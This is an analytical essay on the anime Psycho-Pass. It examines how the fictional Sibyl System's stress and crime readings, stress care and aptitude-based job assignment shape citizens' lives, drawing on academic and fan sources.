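# Hue, stress care and career assignment in Gen Urobuchi's Psycho-Pass: everyday life governed by a score

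## What does the Sibyl System measure, and what was Urobuchi trying to show?

*Psycho-Pass* is a Japanese animated television series about police work in a future Japan where a computer network reads every citizen's state of mind and uses the readings to run the country. Production I.G made the series, and Fuji Television broadcast its 22 episodes between October 2012 and March 2013. Gen Urobuchi created it, planned the overall story and co-wrote most of the scripts with Makoto Fukami. The chief director, Katsuyuki Motohiro, who came from live-action police drama, approached Urobuchi because of *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*, the 2011 dark fantasy series that had made Urobuchi's name. Naoyoshi Shiotani directed alongside Motohiro.

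Urobuchi had much less to do with what came afterwards. He and Fukami did write the 2015 film, in which a South-East Asian country tries out the Japanese system, as Jonathan Clements reports in a 2016 magazine article. But Tow Ubukata took charge of the story for the second season (2014), and Ubukata, Fukami and Ryō Yoshigami wrote the third (2019). Fukami and Yoshigami also split the writing of the three *Sinners of the System* short films (2019). So a rule that first appears in a later instalment isn't necessarily one Urobuchi had in mind.

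The story opens in 2112. According to Filippo Cervelli's *Mindless happiness*, an article on the first season, Japan feeds itself on genetically modified grain, its population has shrunk to a tenth of its twenty-first-century size, and drones along the borders keep everyone else out. The Sibyl System, the network in charge, scans citizens, judges their mental state and abilities, and directs work, welfare and policing accordingly. Siddiqui (2026) writes in *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass* that the Japanese of the series chose the system for the sake of stability while the world outside was at war.

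The viewer learns about this society through Akane Tsunemori, a new Inspector in the Public Safety Bureau. Inspectors are police officers with healthy readings. She supervises Enforcers, who do police work although their own readings mark them as dangerous. One of them, Shinya Kogami, is hunting Shogo Makishima, who arranges murders and wants to bring Sibyl down.

### From the scan to the two readings

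Sibyl has scanners in the streets and on police drones. Stills in *Totalitarian Algorithms and Algorithmic Totalitarianism in George Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four* (Hamrouni, 2024) show others inside a factory and at the entrance of a pharmacy. Each one performs a cymatic scan, a remote reading of the mind invented for the series. Makishima comes closest to explaining it in episode 11, when he speaks of analysing the "force field" of a living body to find out how the person's mind works. Viewers never learn which bodily signal stands for which mental state, or how often the scan is wrong.

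The scan feeds the Psycho-Pass, a constantly updated record of the person's mental state that gives the series its title. Its two most important readings are the Hue and the Crime Coefficient. The Hue is a colour that shows stress, and is called "clear" when healthy and "clouded" when not. Hamrouni lists light blue and pink as good colours, and medium green, steel blue and violet red as bad ones, with darker shades worse. The Crime Coefficient is a number that expresses how likely the person is to commit a crime.

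Citizens are at first expected to deal with a clouding Hue themselves. According to Nakamura's Leiden doctoral thesis, *Emancipation in postmodernity* (2017), people carry pocket testers and have routine checks at school, at work and in hospital. When the colour dulls, they turn to counselling or medication, known here as stress care. The fan-written Psycho-Pass Wiki adds that people who ignore the warnings and whose Hue keeps clouding become latent criminals.

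"Latent criminal" is the legal term for anyone whose Crime Coefficient is over the limit of 100, whether or not they have done anything. Police carry the Dominator, a weapon that reads the target's coefficient on the spot. Below 100, its trigger locks. From 100 to 299, it stuns the target, and the police take them to an isolation facility. Above that range, it kills. Sibyl chooses the setting, and the officer decides only whether to pull the trigger, which Siddiqui counts as a small amount of human discretion.

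Sibyl also measures stress by area. According to the wiki, the "area stress level" averages the readings of everyone in a city block, so one badly disturbed person can raise it enough to set off an alarm and bring the police.

Writers on the series disagree about how the Hue and the Crime Coefficient are related. Siddiqui treats them as separate measures, one of stress and one of the propensity to offend. Nakamura does much the same, calling the coefficient "another set of standards". Hamrouni says that the Hue "naturally depends on" the coefficient, which would make the colour a display of the number. According to the wiki, the dependence runs the other way, and Sibyl calculates the coefficient from the stress level and other biological readings. The closest source to an official account is King (2016), *Fan-favourite interactive adventure is heading west later this year*, an announcement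 from the European publisher of a licensed game. King lists the two as the main components of the Psycho-Pass and derives neither from the other.

In the first episode, a kidnapped woman has committed no crime, but her terror has driven her coefficient into the range where the Dominator kills. Tsunemori stuns Kogami before he can fire, then talks to the woman until the number drops. Distress raises the coefficient and calm lowers it, which fits the wiki's account better than Hamrouni's. However, Siddiqui observes that latent criminals are often more relaxed than the Inspectors who supervise them, since they no longer have a clean record to lose. If the coefficient measured only stress, relaxed people should drift back under the limit, and the Enforcers don't. Most plausibly, then, the colour and the coefficient come from the same scan, and stress is one of several inputs to the coefficient.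 This is an inference, since the series gives no formula, and Hamrouni's version could still be true of how the colour is displayed.

### Several readings, one standard

Nakamura reports that Urobuchi wanted to put the world of the American novelist Philip K. Dick into animation. The obvious model is Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), in which three clairvoyants have visions of crimes and the police arrest the culprits beforehand. Sibyl infers what a person might do from their current condition rather than foreseeing a crime, and the police act on that inference. A Crime Coefficient of 150 describes that condition but doesn't specify a victim, date or place.

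This makes the coefficient a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. Nobody can measure a murder that hasn't happened, good character, or peace of mind, so the scanner's number stands in for dangerousness and its colour for mental health.

Nakamura compares how citizens of the series treat the Psycho-Pass to how people today treat blood pressure or cholesterol. The comparison explains much of why they put up with it. Someone with high blood pressure may feel well and has done nothing wrong, but still accepts, without feeling accused, that a reading above an agreed limit is a reason for tablets and another appointment. If mental health works the same way, a scanner in the street is a public service, and a friend who says your Hue looks cloudy is being kind.

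The comparison fails in two ways. First, high cholesterol mainly endangers the person who has it, while a high Crime Coefficient predicts harm to others, which is why a health check can end in detention or death. Second, doctors trust blood pressure because researchers followed large numbers of people and counted their strokes and heart attacks, but Sibyl's police remove people before anything happens. Once someone with a reading of 150 is in an isolation facility, no one can find out whether that person would have hurt anybody, so the policy prevents researchers from collecting much of the evidence that could test it.

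Sibyl uses three measures: the Hue, the Crime Coefficient and the aptitude grades, which determine what work a person may do. One can still speak of a society governed by a score, because all three judge the condition and make-up of a mind, one authority makes them all, and nothing else about a person seems to carry much weight against them. What people have done counts for little, as the latent criminals show, and so does what they want. Makishima complains in episode 11 that the assessment takes no account of anyone's will. According to the wiki, the Psycho-Pass affects even hobbies, promotion and the choice of friends or a partner.

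The Psycho-Pass also mixes health with virtue. MobyGames' *Psycho-Pass* page reproduces the publisher's blurb for the licensed game, which describes the Psycho-Pass as a value that determines "the morality of an individual's heart and soul". The blurb is advertising copy, but it matches how people in the series behave. Most of the characters no longer notice that a stress reading and a moral verdict are different things.

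The public believes that a machine judges them. In episode 17 Joshu Kasei, the head of the Public Safety Bureau, repeats the official description of Sibyl as a great array of supercomputers working in parallel, then tells the captive Makishima that its core is made of human brains. There are 247 of them by Hamrouni's count, taken from people who were criminally asymptomatic, meaning that their readings stayed healthy whatever crimes they committed. Makishima is also asymptomatic, and Kasei invites him to join. Tsunemori learns what Sibyl is in episode 20, but ordinary citizens never find out.

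### What Urobuchi said he was doing

In a 2012 interview that Nakamura translates, Urobuchi said that he was depicting a "world where people are saved by the control and become happy", not critiquing a controlled society. He added that such a world produces distortions, which the old-fashioned detectives come in to deal with. Motohiro similarly described a population that is wholly subject to numbers and feels no strain from it, and he compared the setting to a mixture of Google and Disneyland.

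Urobuchi also said in *SF Magazine* in 2014, as Cervelli quotes him, that indirect thought control was everywhere in the series and that he had built it all as a "world where peace is kept by not making people think". Clements reports that he called Sibyl's society "a utopia where people become happy by putting a lid on knowledge", one in which people devoted to knowledge become criminals or fall off the career ladder. Clements doesn't say when or where Urobuchi made that remark, so it is slightly weaker evidence than the magazine quotation, but the first season supports it. Cervelli notes that the government has banned the study of history.

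Hamrouni, who reads the happiness as a façade over a totalitarian state and uses the 2014 remark about thought control as evidence, would say these statements don't really fit together. But Urobuchi never says that the happiness is fake. Taken together, his remarks describe people who really are content and who gave up thinking to become so. That is harder to object to than a system whose citizens were all secretly miserable. Hamrouni is more convincing about the people the system locks away, since control hasn't saved them, whatever it does for the majority. Urobuchi's account of his aims doesn't settle how to read the series, but it makes it unlikely that the contented citizens in the background are there only as dupes.

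Urobuchi named another theme, "fear", in *Gen Urobuchi*, a 2014 interview with Kemps for Anime News Network. Asked how Makishima would feel about the present day, Urobuchi thought he could find happiness and freedom in it. He added that fear was among the most important things he had wanted to convey, and that it lay behind Makishima's sense of having no place. He didn't say what the other characters are afraid of. Siddiqui offers one possible answer, that Inspectors dread the day a reading shows their own Hue has clouded, and that everyone else does too, less acutely. If that is right, Sibyl's measurement of stress also causes stress.

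Fukami also described Urobuchi's aims in December 2019, when he appeared on a programme streamed by the broadcaster Animax with Kō Ishiyama, an AI researcher, to discuss whether anyone could build Sibyl. According to Morrissy's summary in *Psycho-Pass Writer, AI Researcher Discuss Fact vs. Fiction of Sibyl System*, Fukami said that Urobuchi had not intended "a mere dystopia" and had meant the series as a serious attempt to work out how such technology would affect every part of life. This is a colleague's paraphrase from seven years later, in translation, but it agrees with what Urobuchi himself said in 2012.

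Ishiyama thought that parts of Sibyl already existed, because analysts were combining artificial intelligence with large amounts of data to estimate who might commit a crime, and counter-terrorism services were applying the method to people's movements. He thought a full Sibyl might become possible if scientists managed to reverse-engineer the brain. Fukami doubted that the brain would be enough. He brought up a theory that it works like a radio receiver tuned to the rest of the body, so a scan of the head alone would miss part of the mind. Ishiyama saw more difficulty in deciding what to do with such data and in defining a "good person", including whether it is enough to have committed no crime and what to make of thoughts that someone never acts on. Urobuchi took no part in this conversation, and the comparisons with real technology are Ishiyama's.

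## How do citizens keep their Hue clear, and what does the treatment cost them?

The morning after she shot Kogami to save the kidnapped woman, Tsunemori starts her second day as an Inspector still badly shaken. Her household assistant, a holographic jellyfish, nevertheless reports a clear powder-blue Hue, according to The Mary Sue's *Psycho-Pass Newbie Recap*. The assistant changes her clothes and the look of her flat, and over breakfast it mentions supplements against "mental contamination", which Tsunemori doesn't take. The recap already suspects that most people owe a clear reading to medication.

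The next scene fits that suspicion. Tsunemori goes out to eat with two friends, Yuki Funahara and Kaori Minase, and we learn that she doesn't struggle with her mental health the way most people do. Random Curiosity's *Those Capable*, a blog post on the episode, guesses that such calm must be very attractive in this society. A commenter on the post attributes the phrase "mental beauty" to one of the friends.

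The same phrase is central to *Psychiatric Disability, the Human Monster, and the World of Psycho-Pass* (Sanchez, 2018), which calls mental beauty the society's main obsession. Sanchez attributes this to technology having made most physical worries easy to deal with. Holograms take care of clothes and looks, and when two police officers each lose an arm, they return to work with mechanical ones and nobody mentions pain. A calm mind is much harder to achieve. People therefore treat the Hue a little like their complexion, as something that reflects on them and that they can buy products to improve.

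Outdoors, scanners keep reading everyone's Hue, and the authorities try to keep the readings down. Police drones wear cute cartoon holograms, and Tsunemori and the Enforcer Tomomi Masaoka put on similar costumes to search a shopping mall. According to the Psycho-Pass Wiki, the presence of Enforcers alone can cloud someone's Hue. The wiki also describes a "Psycho-Hazard", in which one person's bad reading spreads to others, so it makes sense to be choosy about company. Sanchez thinks citizens need all this protection because they have never learned to be resilient, but the protection may also be part of the reason they never learn.

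The youth they are looking for in the mall, Yamane, hasn't been through anything extraordinary. His girlfriend left him because Sibyl had matched her better with someone else, and he wants revenge. When Masaoka reads his Crime Coefficient, it stands at 126.3. (The Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Those Capable* takes the motive from the novel version.)

### Why people treat the reading

A citizen can't easily hide a slow decline, because the Psycho-Pass includes a graph of readings over time. On the display, black bars mark the clouding. Hues range from white, when perfectly clear, to black, when clouded beyond recognition. Sanchez describes a social ladder on which people with lighter Hues have better chances of advancement and people sink lower as their Hues darken.

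Akira Kitazawa, an explosives expert who turns to bombing in the second season, with its story by Ubukata, is a good example. The Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Scales of Justice* says his career faltered after it emerged that his coefficient tended to rise under pressure.

Crossing the legal limit is far worse. Kogami tells Yayoi Kunizuka, a musician in detention, that latent criminals rarely improve enough to return to their old lives. Staff keep them alone in their cells and give them therapy and medication, but ban artistic activity on the theory that it endangers their readings, so Kunizuka can't play her guitar. The Enforcer Shusei Kagari went into isolation at age five. Sanchez concludes that the treatment doesn't help enough and can make people worse.

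The series suggests that stress care works on passing distress but does much less when the cause continues. The woman kidnapped in the first episode recovers well in therapy, but her terror had an obvious cause, and that cause was gone. The long-term detainees have lost their liberty, companionship and often their occupation, and the staff are trying to calm them in conditions that would upset most people.

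Holcombe, in *The Horror of Serenity*, describes how Yoshika Okubo, a pupil at the girls' boarding school Oso Academy, tries to bear her stepfather's sexual harassment while her Hue slowly darkens. If it darkens too far, the state will lock her up. Medication might brighten her Hue, but it wouldn't stop the harassment. Other people pass their stress on, like the factory workers in episode 3 who keep their own Hues clear by bullying a colleague.

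### Inspectors and the fear of clouding

Inspectors can't avoid the sights that cloud a Hue, because their job is to investigate them. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* calls rising readings an "occupational hazard" of the police. Random Curiosity's *Invitation from the Abyss* points out that the Bureau checks its Inspectors regularly so that it can step in early. Still, Masaoka and Kogami were both detectives before they became Enforcers.

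Nobuchika Ginoza, Tsunemori's senior colleague, sees both Masaoka, his father, and Kogami, his former partner, every day. Holcombe describes Ginoza as struggling daily to meet the system's requirements, and by episode 13 his coefficient is rising. By episode 19 his Hue is a real problem, but he avoids intensive therapy so that he can keep searching for Makishima and for Kogami, who has left the Bureau. By the end of the season he is an Enforcer himself. The incentive to treat a cloudy Hue is strong, but Ginoza puts his work first even though he has more reason than almost anyone to fear the reading.

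Random Curiosity wondered whether Sibyl had a built-in safeguard that raises the coefficient of anyone who starts to question it, since this seemed to have happened to both Masaoka and Ginoza. Tsunemori's case counts against that theory, because she comes to doubt the system at least as seriously as they do and her reading stays healthy. A simpler explanation is that people who have built their lives on the system find it stressful to doubt it, and that Tsunemori copes with stress unusually well.

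If worrying about the reading is itself stressful, it should create a feedback loop in which a dull Hue worries its owner and the worry dulls it further. Sanchez raises this possibility without claiming that it happens. She adds that a person whom fear had turned into a latent criminal would look like proof that the system works. Siddiqui describes a behavioural loop, in which people who learn that they are latent criminals often decide they have nothing left to lose and then commit crimes.

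In the first season, the Inspectors dread a worse reading and the kidnapped woman's coefficient rises with her distress, but no scene seems to complete the loop by clearly showing someone's reading rise *because* they are worried about it. Ginoza comes closest, but he has many other troubles that would explain his rising reading. The Enforcers' coefficients stay high even when they are relaxed, which counts slightly against a strong loop, though working around murderers every day could also keep them high. The loop is plausible for people near the limit but unproven for everyone else.

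Stress care would also help limit such a loop, because an anxious citizen can take something to calm down before the next scan. This works as long as people know when to stop taking it.

### Roichi Oryo and eustress deficiency

Roichi Oryo was an artist before Sibyl existed. His daughter Rikako is the Oso Academy pupil whose murders occupy episodes 6 to 8. His pictures showed the broken and dismembered bodies of girls, and people found them both beautiful and disturbing. Makishima, who tells his story in episode 7, says that Oryo had strict morals and painted cruelty because he believed people could control it in themselves only if they knew it was there.

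After the Psycho-Pass arrived, scanners could detect a troubled mind and clinics could treat it, so people no longer needed to examine themselves and the pictures lost their purpose. According to Holcombe, Oryo embraced the change and gave up his art.

Accounts of what went wrong next for Oryo differ a little. In the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Language of the Chinese Orchid*, the new assessments complete his mission and leave his life without meaning. Holcombe says that part of him was also uneasy about a society in which nobody had to take responsibility for their own evil, and that he used stress care to quiet the unease. The review blog Lost in Anime describes despair, followed by addiction to artificial stress reducers. These versions fit together well enough. Oryo lost his purpose, felt bad about it, and treated the feeling as his society recommends.

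When viewers first see him, he is lying in hospital. A nurse assures Rikako that he knows she is there and is happy to see her, but Rikako knows he is aware of nothing. In a voice-over, she calls the disease "serenity" and says no one will ever eradicate it, because people wished for it. Soon afterwards, his heart stops. Rikako, who has her own complaint about the lives this society assigns, can't forgive him for abandoning his duty as an artist halfway. She takes over that duty by making sculptures from the bodies of murdered schoolmates, including Okubo's.

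His illness is eustress deficiency. Eustress is a real term in psychology for the moderate stress that does people good, but the illness is fictional. Random Curiosity's *Symbolism of Bletilla Striata* explains that anti-stress treatment removes the stimulation a mind would normally have to respond to. The autonomic nervous system, which produces the fight-or-flight response, then wastes away from disuse, and the body eventually falls into a vegetative state. The Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Eustress Deficiency* describes the last stage as a serene coma, which continues until the vital functions shut down and the patient dies of heart failure. The full name, "eustress deficiency cerebral infarction", borrows the medical term for a common kind of stroke in which brain tissue dies for lack of blood.

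A careful patient could end up like this because the Hue seems to show only when someone has too much stress, not too little. Blood pressure can be too high or too low, but a clearer Hue always counts as an improvement. Oryo's Hue was presumably excellent while he was falling ill, so every dose would have seemed to work.

Calm alone may not be fatal. The wiki lists three causes that act together: a life without stress, too much mental care, and the loss of a personal reason to live. All three applied to Oryo, so we can't tell from his case which mattered most. Someone who takes a lot of stress care but still has a reason to live might be safe.

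Claims about how common the illness is also call for some caution, because they depend largely on Makishima. In his conversation with Toyohisa Senguji, the rich owner of a cybernetics company, the illness accounts for most of the deaths that doctors record as heart failure of unknown cause, and life expectancy is falling despite advances in medicine. Makishima recommends some stress as a preventive. But he wants to bring Sibyl down, so he is not a neutral source, and Random Curiosity asked how he could know these figures when the government would have to hide them. The hospital scene does confirm that the illness exists, and Rikako mentions many other patients.

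Senguji keeps himself stimulated by hunting people for sport. He is over a hundred years old, and only his brain is still human (Lost in Anime, *Psycho-Pass 09*, 2012). In a television interview in episode 9, he argues that everyone is already a cyborg (Metanorn, 2012). Stress care fits that argument rather well, because in a sense a machine has taken over part of citizens' self-control, even if their bodies are entirely their own. Oryo wanted people to recognise their own cruelty and restrain it, but the citizens of Sibyl's Japan can leave the recognising to a scanner and much of the restraint to medication.

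Random Curiosity makes a related comparison with nirvana, the Buddhist and Hindu release from suffering. People reach nirvana through inner discipline, while Sibyl's citizens get their peace from treatment. Rikako goes further, drawing on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard to argue that nobody can know hope without knowing despair. Lost in Anime points out that Kierkegaard thought of despair as a sickness, which makes him an awkward authority for someone who wants to spread it. People may need some stress, but it doesn't follow that they need Rikako's sculptures.

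### The illness and the treatment in later instalments

The fourth episode of Ubukata's second season returns to eustress deficiency, which most people by then take for an urban legend. A man named Koki Mima seizes a medical facility, strips his hostages and kills them one at a time to raise the others' stress. He says he has recovered from the illness and wants to save people from it. Kasei, the Bureau's chief, calls it a "groundless delusion" but admits that the idea would be a problem if it spread.

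Mima claims to have recovered from the illness, which ends in death in Oryo's story, but his word is the only evidence. He wants to cure people of too little stress, and his method is disastrous in a society that kills people for having too much. The Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Salvation of Job* records that his own coefficient first reads only 76, while his hostages are already over the limit. The police who storm the building kill them all, along with Risa Aoyanagi, an Inspector trapped among them, whose coefficient has reached 343.7.

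*Sinners of the System Case.1* (2019), written by Yoshigami, moves stress care into an isolation facility called Sanctuary. Drugs, therapy and regular work keep the inmates calm there while they handle nuclear waste. Oryo at least chose his own treatment, to get rid of a feeling he didn't want. At Sanctuary the people in charge need the inmates to be calm, even though fear would be a sensible reaction to the work. A good reading there shows that the treatment is working, but not whether the inmates are safe.

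## How does Sibyl decide what work people do?

Citizens with a healthy Psycho-Pass get their work through the aptitude assessment, in which Sibyl grades their fitness for particular ministries, companies and occupations. Viewers first hear about it in the second episode, when Tsunemori, Funahara and Minase talk about their careers over lunch.

Writers on the series disagree about how much power a grade has. Aparisi-França (2020), in *No Rest for the Wicked*, writes that Sibyl decides the profession of every Japanese citizen. Hamrouni goes further, writing that everyone who finishes high school must take the test, that the result determines which ministry or job they go to, and that people who don't comply end up in a correctional facility or dead. Bracher's account, in *The price of peace and the illusion of freedom*, is milder and fits the lunch scene better. In it, everyone takes the exam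 and can work only in jobs that Sibyl considers suitable, but someone suited to several may choose among them.

On Bracher's account, a grade works like an entry requirement. A bad grade rules out a job, and a good one allows people to take the job without forcing them to. How free people are then depends on how many options they have. Tsunemori had nineteen, but Bracher says that her friends did not have that kind of choice. Someone with only one suitable occupation has in practice been assigned to it, so Aparisi-França's description may be accurate for much of the population, even though it is wrong about Tsunemori.

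The entertainment site CBR adds that employers can see the scores. That would keep people out of most jobs Sibyl judges unsuitable for them without punishment, since a company that trusts Sibyl has little reason to hire them. Hamrouni's only example of a person punished for defying a career decision is the musician Rina Takizaki, and he seems to have her story wrong (discussed below).

### When people take it

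The sources also conflict about the schooling that comes before the assessment. According to Cervelli, Sibyl abolished universities and left a system of six years of primary school, four of middle school and four of high school. But the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Akane Tsunemori* gives Akane what looks like a university degree. After leaving Hongou Secondary School in March 2108, she majored in psychology in the natural science faculty of Hongou Higher Education for four years, graduating in March 2112. She was then at the Public Safety Bureau's training centre from April to October.

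Most of these accounts agree if "Higher Education" is just a grand name for the last four years of school. Tsunemori's dates would then match Cervelli's scheme exactly, since a child who started at six would finish at about twenty and go straight into job training. That also agrees with Hamrouni's statement that the test follows high school. This is a guess, but its only assumption is that the school has an odd name. CBR's claim that people take the tests early in life doesn't fit, unless there are earlier rounds that nobody else mentions.

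CBR also says that the assessment combines an intelligence scan with the Psycho-Pass to work out what jobs suit a person's temperament and intellect. If so, the aptitude grades depend partly on the Hue, and someone could lose a career because of a bad year.

### Tsunemori's nineteen A grades

Tsunemori received an A for thirteen ministries and agencies and for six companies. She was the only one of more than 500 students to get an A for the Public Safety Bureau. According to CBR, she could have had a more prestigious job in engineering or technology. Shion Karanomori, the Bureau's analyst and doctor, seems to think more highly of the post. She assumes an Inspector is on the fast track and asks Tsunemori to install a swimming pool and a bar once she is in charge.

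Tsunemori was looking for purpose rather than prestige. Over dinner, she tells Kagari that if she was the only one with that grade, there had to be something at the Bureau that only she could do. She hoped to discover there "why I was born here and now", in the Psycho-Pass Wiki's transcription.

This isn't very good reasoning. One A among 500 students shows that the grade was rare in her group, but it doesn't show that nobody else could do the work, and Ginoza was already doing it when she arrived. Her reasoning is understandable, though, because the assessment had found that she could do nearly everything well. Her nineteen top grades gave her no reason to prefer one job over another, so she used the rarity of one of them to decide.

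Sibyl therefore gives the least guidance to the people it rates most highly. Someone with a single good grade knows where to work, but Tsunemori had to worry about her choice, much as a talented student does today. The Mary Sue attributes her anxiety to knowing that she had options, "probably the greatest luxury in this world".

The job doesn't give Akane a purpose either, at least at first. Masaoka tells her that at a crime scene an Inspector only has to bring the Enforcers and make sure they don't slack off. A visit to Kogami in hospital reassures her. He admits that he had shot latent criminals for years on the weapon's orders and had stopped thinking about it. Because she decided for herself what was right, he says, he might be able to work under her as a detective and not just as a dog. Sibyl's A grade for her therefore looks correct, but the evidence for it is that she stopped an officer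 from carrying out Sibyl's judgement. The assessment may have detected that independence, or she may be good at the job for reasons it missed.

Two commenters on Random Curiosity's post about the episode disagree about whether Tsunemori really chose her job. One argues that she had every opportunity to ignore Sibyl's advice. The other suggests that Sibyl gave her the opportunity only because it had calculated that she wouldn't take it. Nothing on screen rules that out, but it wouldn't make much difference if it were true, because her friends could probably have predicted her choice too, and she could still have chosen something else.

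### Funahara and Kagari

At the lunch, Funahara says that work that needs doing is done "by those capable of doing it", and that this is "the grace bestowed upon mankind by Sibyl". The line sounds like an official motto. Random Curiosity compares it to a religious saying, and Hamrouni treats it as Sibyl's guiding principle.

The motto is a promise that competent people will do society's work, not that they will like it. Funahara is a little envious of Tsunemori's abilities and scores, according to the wiki, although Bracher describes the lunch as gentle teasing. She isn't miserable, and she apparently believes what she is reciting, but she would still have liked more than one career to choose from.

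Kagari's reaction is much angrier. He flirts with Tsunemori at the start of the dinner, then turns on her when he realises she is complaining about having had too many possibilities. He never had any, because a scan marked him as a latent criminal at five. He describes Sibyl as a system that tells people which way of living will make them happiest, which is fairly bitter coming from him, since the only life it had picked out for him was in isolation. He also says that Tsunemori is like someone from before Sibyl existed.

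Flagged people generally lose the right to work and to marry, according to The Mary Sue's recap of the first episode. Sanchez explains that they can leave detention only if Sibyl finds that they have an aptitude for being an Enforcer. A latent criminal with that aptitude can turn the work down, but must then stay in the cell.

Masaoka thinks that committing crimes and cracking down on them both take a talent for dealing with criminal behaviour, and that this talent is why his Crime Coefficient is so high. If he's right, the same trait got him thrown out of ordinary society and hired by its police. Karanomori, who is also a latent criminal, is a licensed physician. She complains that the government has made her laboratory care for the Bureau's staff on top of its other work. Sibyl agrees that she is fit to be a doctor, but Random Curiosity suspects that she gets a heavier load than a doctor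 with a clear Hue would.

### Artists, officials and couples

Episode 12 extends the assessment to the arts. Urobuchi didn't write it; Random Curiosity's *Devil's Crossroad* credits the script to a newcomer, Aya Takaha. An official broadcast in the episode says that the aptitude test "guarantees you a stable life" and has created a world where anyone can enjoy art. Making art for a living is more restricted. The Fandom Post's *Psycho-Pass Episode #12 Anime Review* explains that Sibyl decides which artists have the talent and temperament to succeed, and so keeps those with no chance from spending their lives on a dream. Before her detention, Kunizuka played in a Sibyl-approved band and faced contempt from musicians who played without approval.

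Rina Takizaki, whom Kunizuka loved, was one of the rebels. In The Fandom Post's account, Kunizuka corners her and tries to fire a Dominator that Kogami has lent her, but the weapon doesn't work because Kunizuka isn't yet an Enforcer, and Takizaki gets away. Hamrouni writes instead that the authorities tracked down and "eliminated" Takizaki and her band because she had no authorisation. But the police were looking for activists who were supplying petrol bombs for a campaign against Sibyl, not for unlicensed guitarists. Unapproved musicians evidently do perform in the arts district, so Sibyl's approval seems to control who can have a career in music more than who can play.

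Kunizuka's story is better evidence of Sibyl's control over work. Sibyl had approved her as a musician, but she lost that career when her Hue clouded, for reasons the episode doesn't explain. In detention she kept hoping to return to music, while the staff refused her requests for guitar strings. Kogami eventually brought her some and warned her that her Hue would probably get worse the longer she stayed. By then Sibyl had marked her as a potential Enforcer, and she took the job. Random Curiosity compares her to the many people today whose circumstances determine their profession, but in her case a single authority judged her fit for music, ended that career and then made her the only other offer.

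Sibyl also selects officials. Takizaki, a revolutionary, calls elections a sham because the politicians are figureheads and Sibyl chooses all the bureaucrats. She is hardly neutral, but Tsunemori's thirteen A grades from ministries and agencies support her claim about the bureaucrats. In the third season, by Ubukata, Fukami and Yoshigami, Karina Komiya runs for governor of Tokyo. She has followed Sibyl's recommendations for most of her life, first as a child star and then as a pop idol. Eisenbeis, reviewing the fourth episode in *Psycho-Pass 3*, thinks Komiya would gladly give up her free will for a happy life. She has also lost many friends because of her rise, and more than a few of them became latent criminals because of what she did.

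Cervelli reports that Sibyl also coordinates relationships and marriages. Yamane, the youth in the shopping mall, lost his girlfriend to a better match. We don't know that she had to leave him. She may simply have followed advice, which may have been good. But a boyfriend, unlike a job, can be hurt when someone leaves for a better match. The new couple's compatibility score doesn't account for that hurt, which in Yamane's case showed up in his Crime Coefficient.

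### The case for letting Sibyl choose

Kasei gives Ginoza the official case for Sibyl in episode 13. She says that thanks to Sibyl, the world has "achieved the greatest happiness for the greatest number of people", and that people planning their lives ask for its judgement "rather than agonize over it". The first phrase is the slogan of utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges policies by how much happiness they produce overall.

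Kasei's argument for the system is serious, even though she has every reason to praise it. Cervelli describes a country with full employment and no competition for jobs, which he likens to socialism. Nobody there spends ten years on music before learning that they are mediocre at it. CBR, which elsewhere prefers Tsunemori's way of choosing, concedes that the assessment is a good way to run a society and saves people from not knowing what to do with their lives. Urobuchi meant these citizens' contentment to be real, so it would be unfair to answer that they must be secretly unhappy.

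Nakamura accepts that Sibyl's citizens enjoy security and stability but still calls their condition domination. She uses the series to challenge Ken Booth, a theorist of international relations who argued that real security is the same thing as emancipation, meaning the removal of whatever stops people from doing what they would freely choose. Sibyl's citizens are a difficult case for Booth because they have a great deal of security and little emancipation. Since they are fictional, they can't show that this combination is common, but they make it easier to imagine and to ask what would be wrong with it.

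### Which objections would survive a perfect test?

Even if the assessment never made a mistake, it would matter whether it predicted competence or happiness. Funahara's motto is about who can do the work, while Kagari's description is about who will be happy doing it. A flawless test of competence could put a brilliant accountant in a job she hates. CBR objects that work suited to someone's grades may not suit them personally, and a test that also predicted happiness would fully meet that objection.

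Rikako Oryo's complaint is harder to answer. In episode 6 she says that people can't choose the life they wish for and have to be satisfied with "a happiness forced upon us", while their real dreams go unfulfilled. Even if a perfect test showed that she would be happier in the life it recommends, that wouldn't settle her complaint, because she wants her dream for its own sake. What she does to her schoolmates doesn't invalidate the complaint, since Kunizuka, who only wants to play the guitar, could make it too.

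In episode 11, Makishima complains that the assessment ignores people's wills. This seems easier to address, since Sibyl could ask people what they want and count the answer. He also asks Tsunemori whether people who base their lives on Sibyl's oracle, without consulting their own will, have any value at all. He is holding Funahara hostage at the time, and because Tsunemori's Dominator can't read him as a criminal, he dares her to shoot him with an ordinary gun. She can't bring herself to hit him, and he kills Funahara.

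One can reject his contempt for Funahara and still think it is worth something to make one's own decisions, even when someone else could have predicted them or made better ones. More accurate assignments would not refute that claim. How much it is worth depends on whether people can safely ignore the advice they are given. People have always taken advice from parents and teachers, and nobody thinks less of them for it, provided that they could have ignored it without ruining themselves. Tsunemori could have done so, but Funahara probably couldn't, if the employers could all see her grades.

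Hamrouni mainly compares Sibyl with Big Brother in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but also uses the Grand Inquisitor from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880) to help explain how such a system works. In that story, Christ returns to sixteenth-century Seville, and the Church turns him away because he offers people freedom. The Inquisitor believes that people can't bear freedom and would rather have bread, comfort and someone to decide for them. Kasei's remark about agonising over choices is very close to this. Hamrouni also argues that Sibyl's benefits are illusory, citing problems such as overmedicated patients and falling life expectancy, but these are objections to a system that works badly. If the test were perfect and the doctors honest, he would have to argue that giving up freedom for comfort is a bad exchange even when Sibyl provides the comfort. He does believe this,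 because he counts the loss of freedom as a harm in itself, but here he relies on the same value as Makishima.

Tsunemori is some evidence against the Inquisitor's view, because she has choices and worries about them, yet her Hue stays clear. But she copes unusually well with nearly everything, so her case is weak evidence about whether Funahara would have enjoyed having nineteen offers.

Greater accuracy wouldn't help the people who lose out either, since serving "the greatest number" doesn't mean serving everyone. Better matchmaking would still leave someone in Yamane's position whenever a person left for a better partner, and a better career test would do nothing for Kagari while his other score bars him from ordinary jobs. Accuracy could even make things slightly worse for people with poor grades, because a rejected applicant could no longer tell herself that the exam was unfair.

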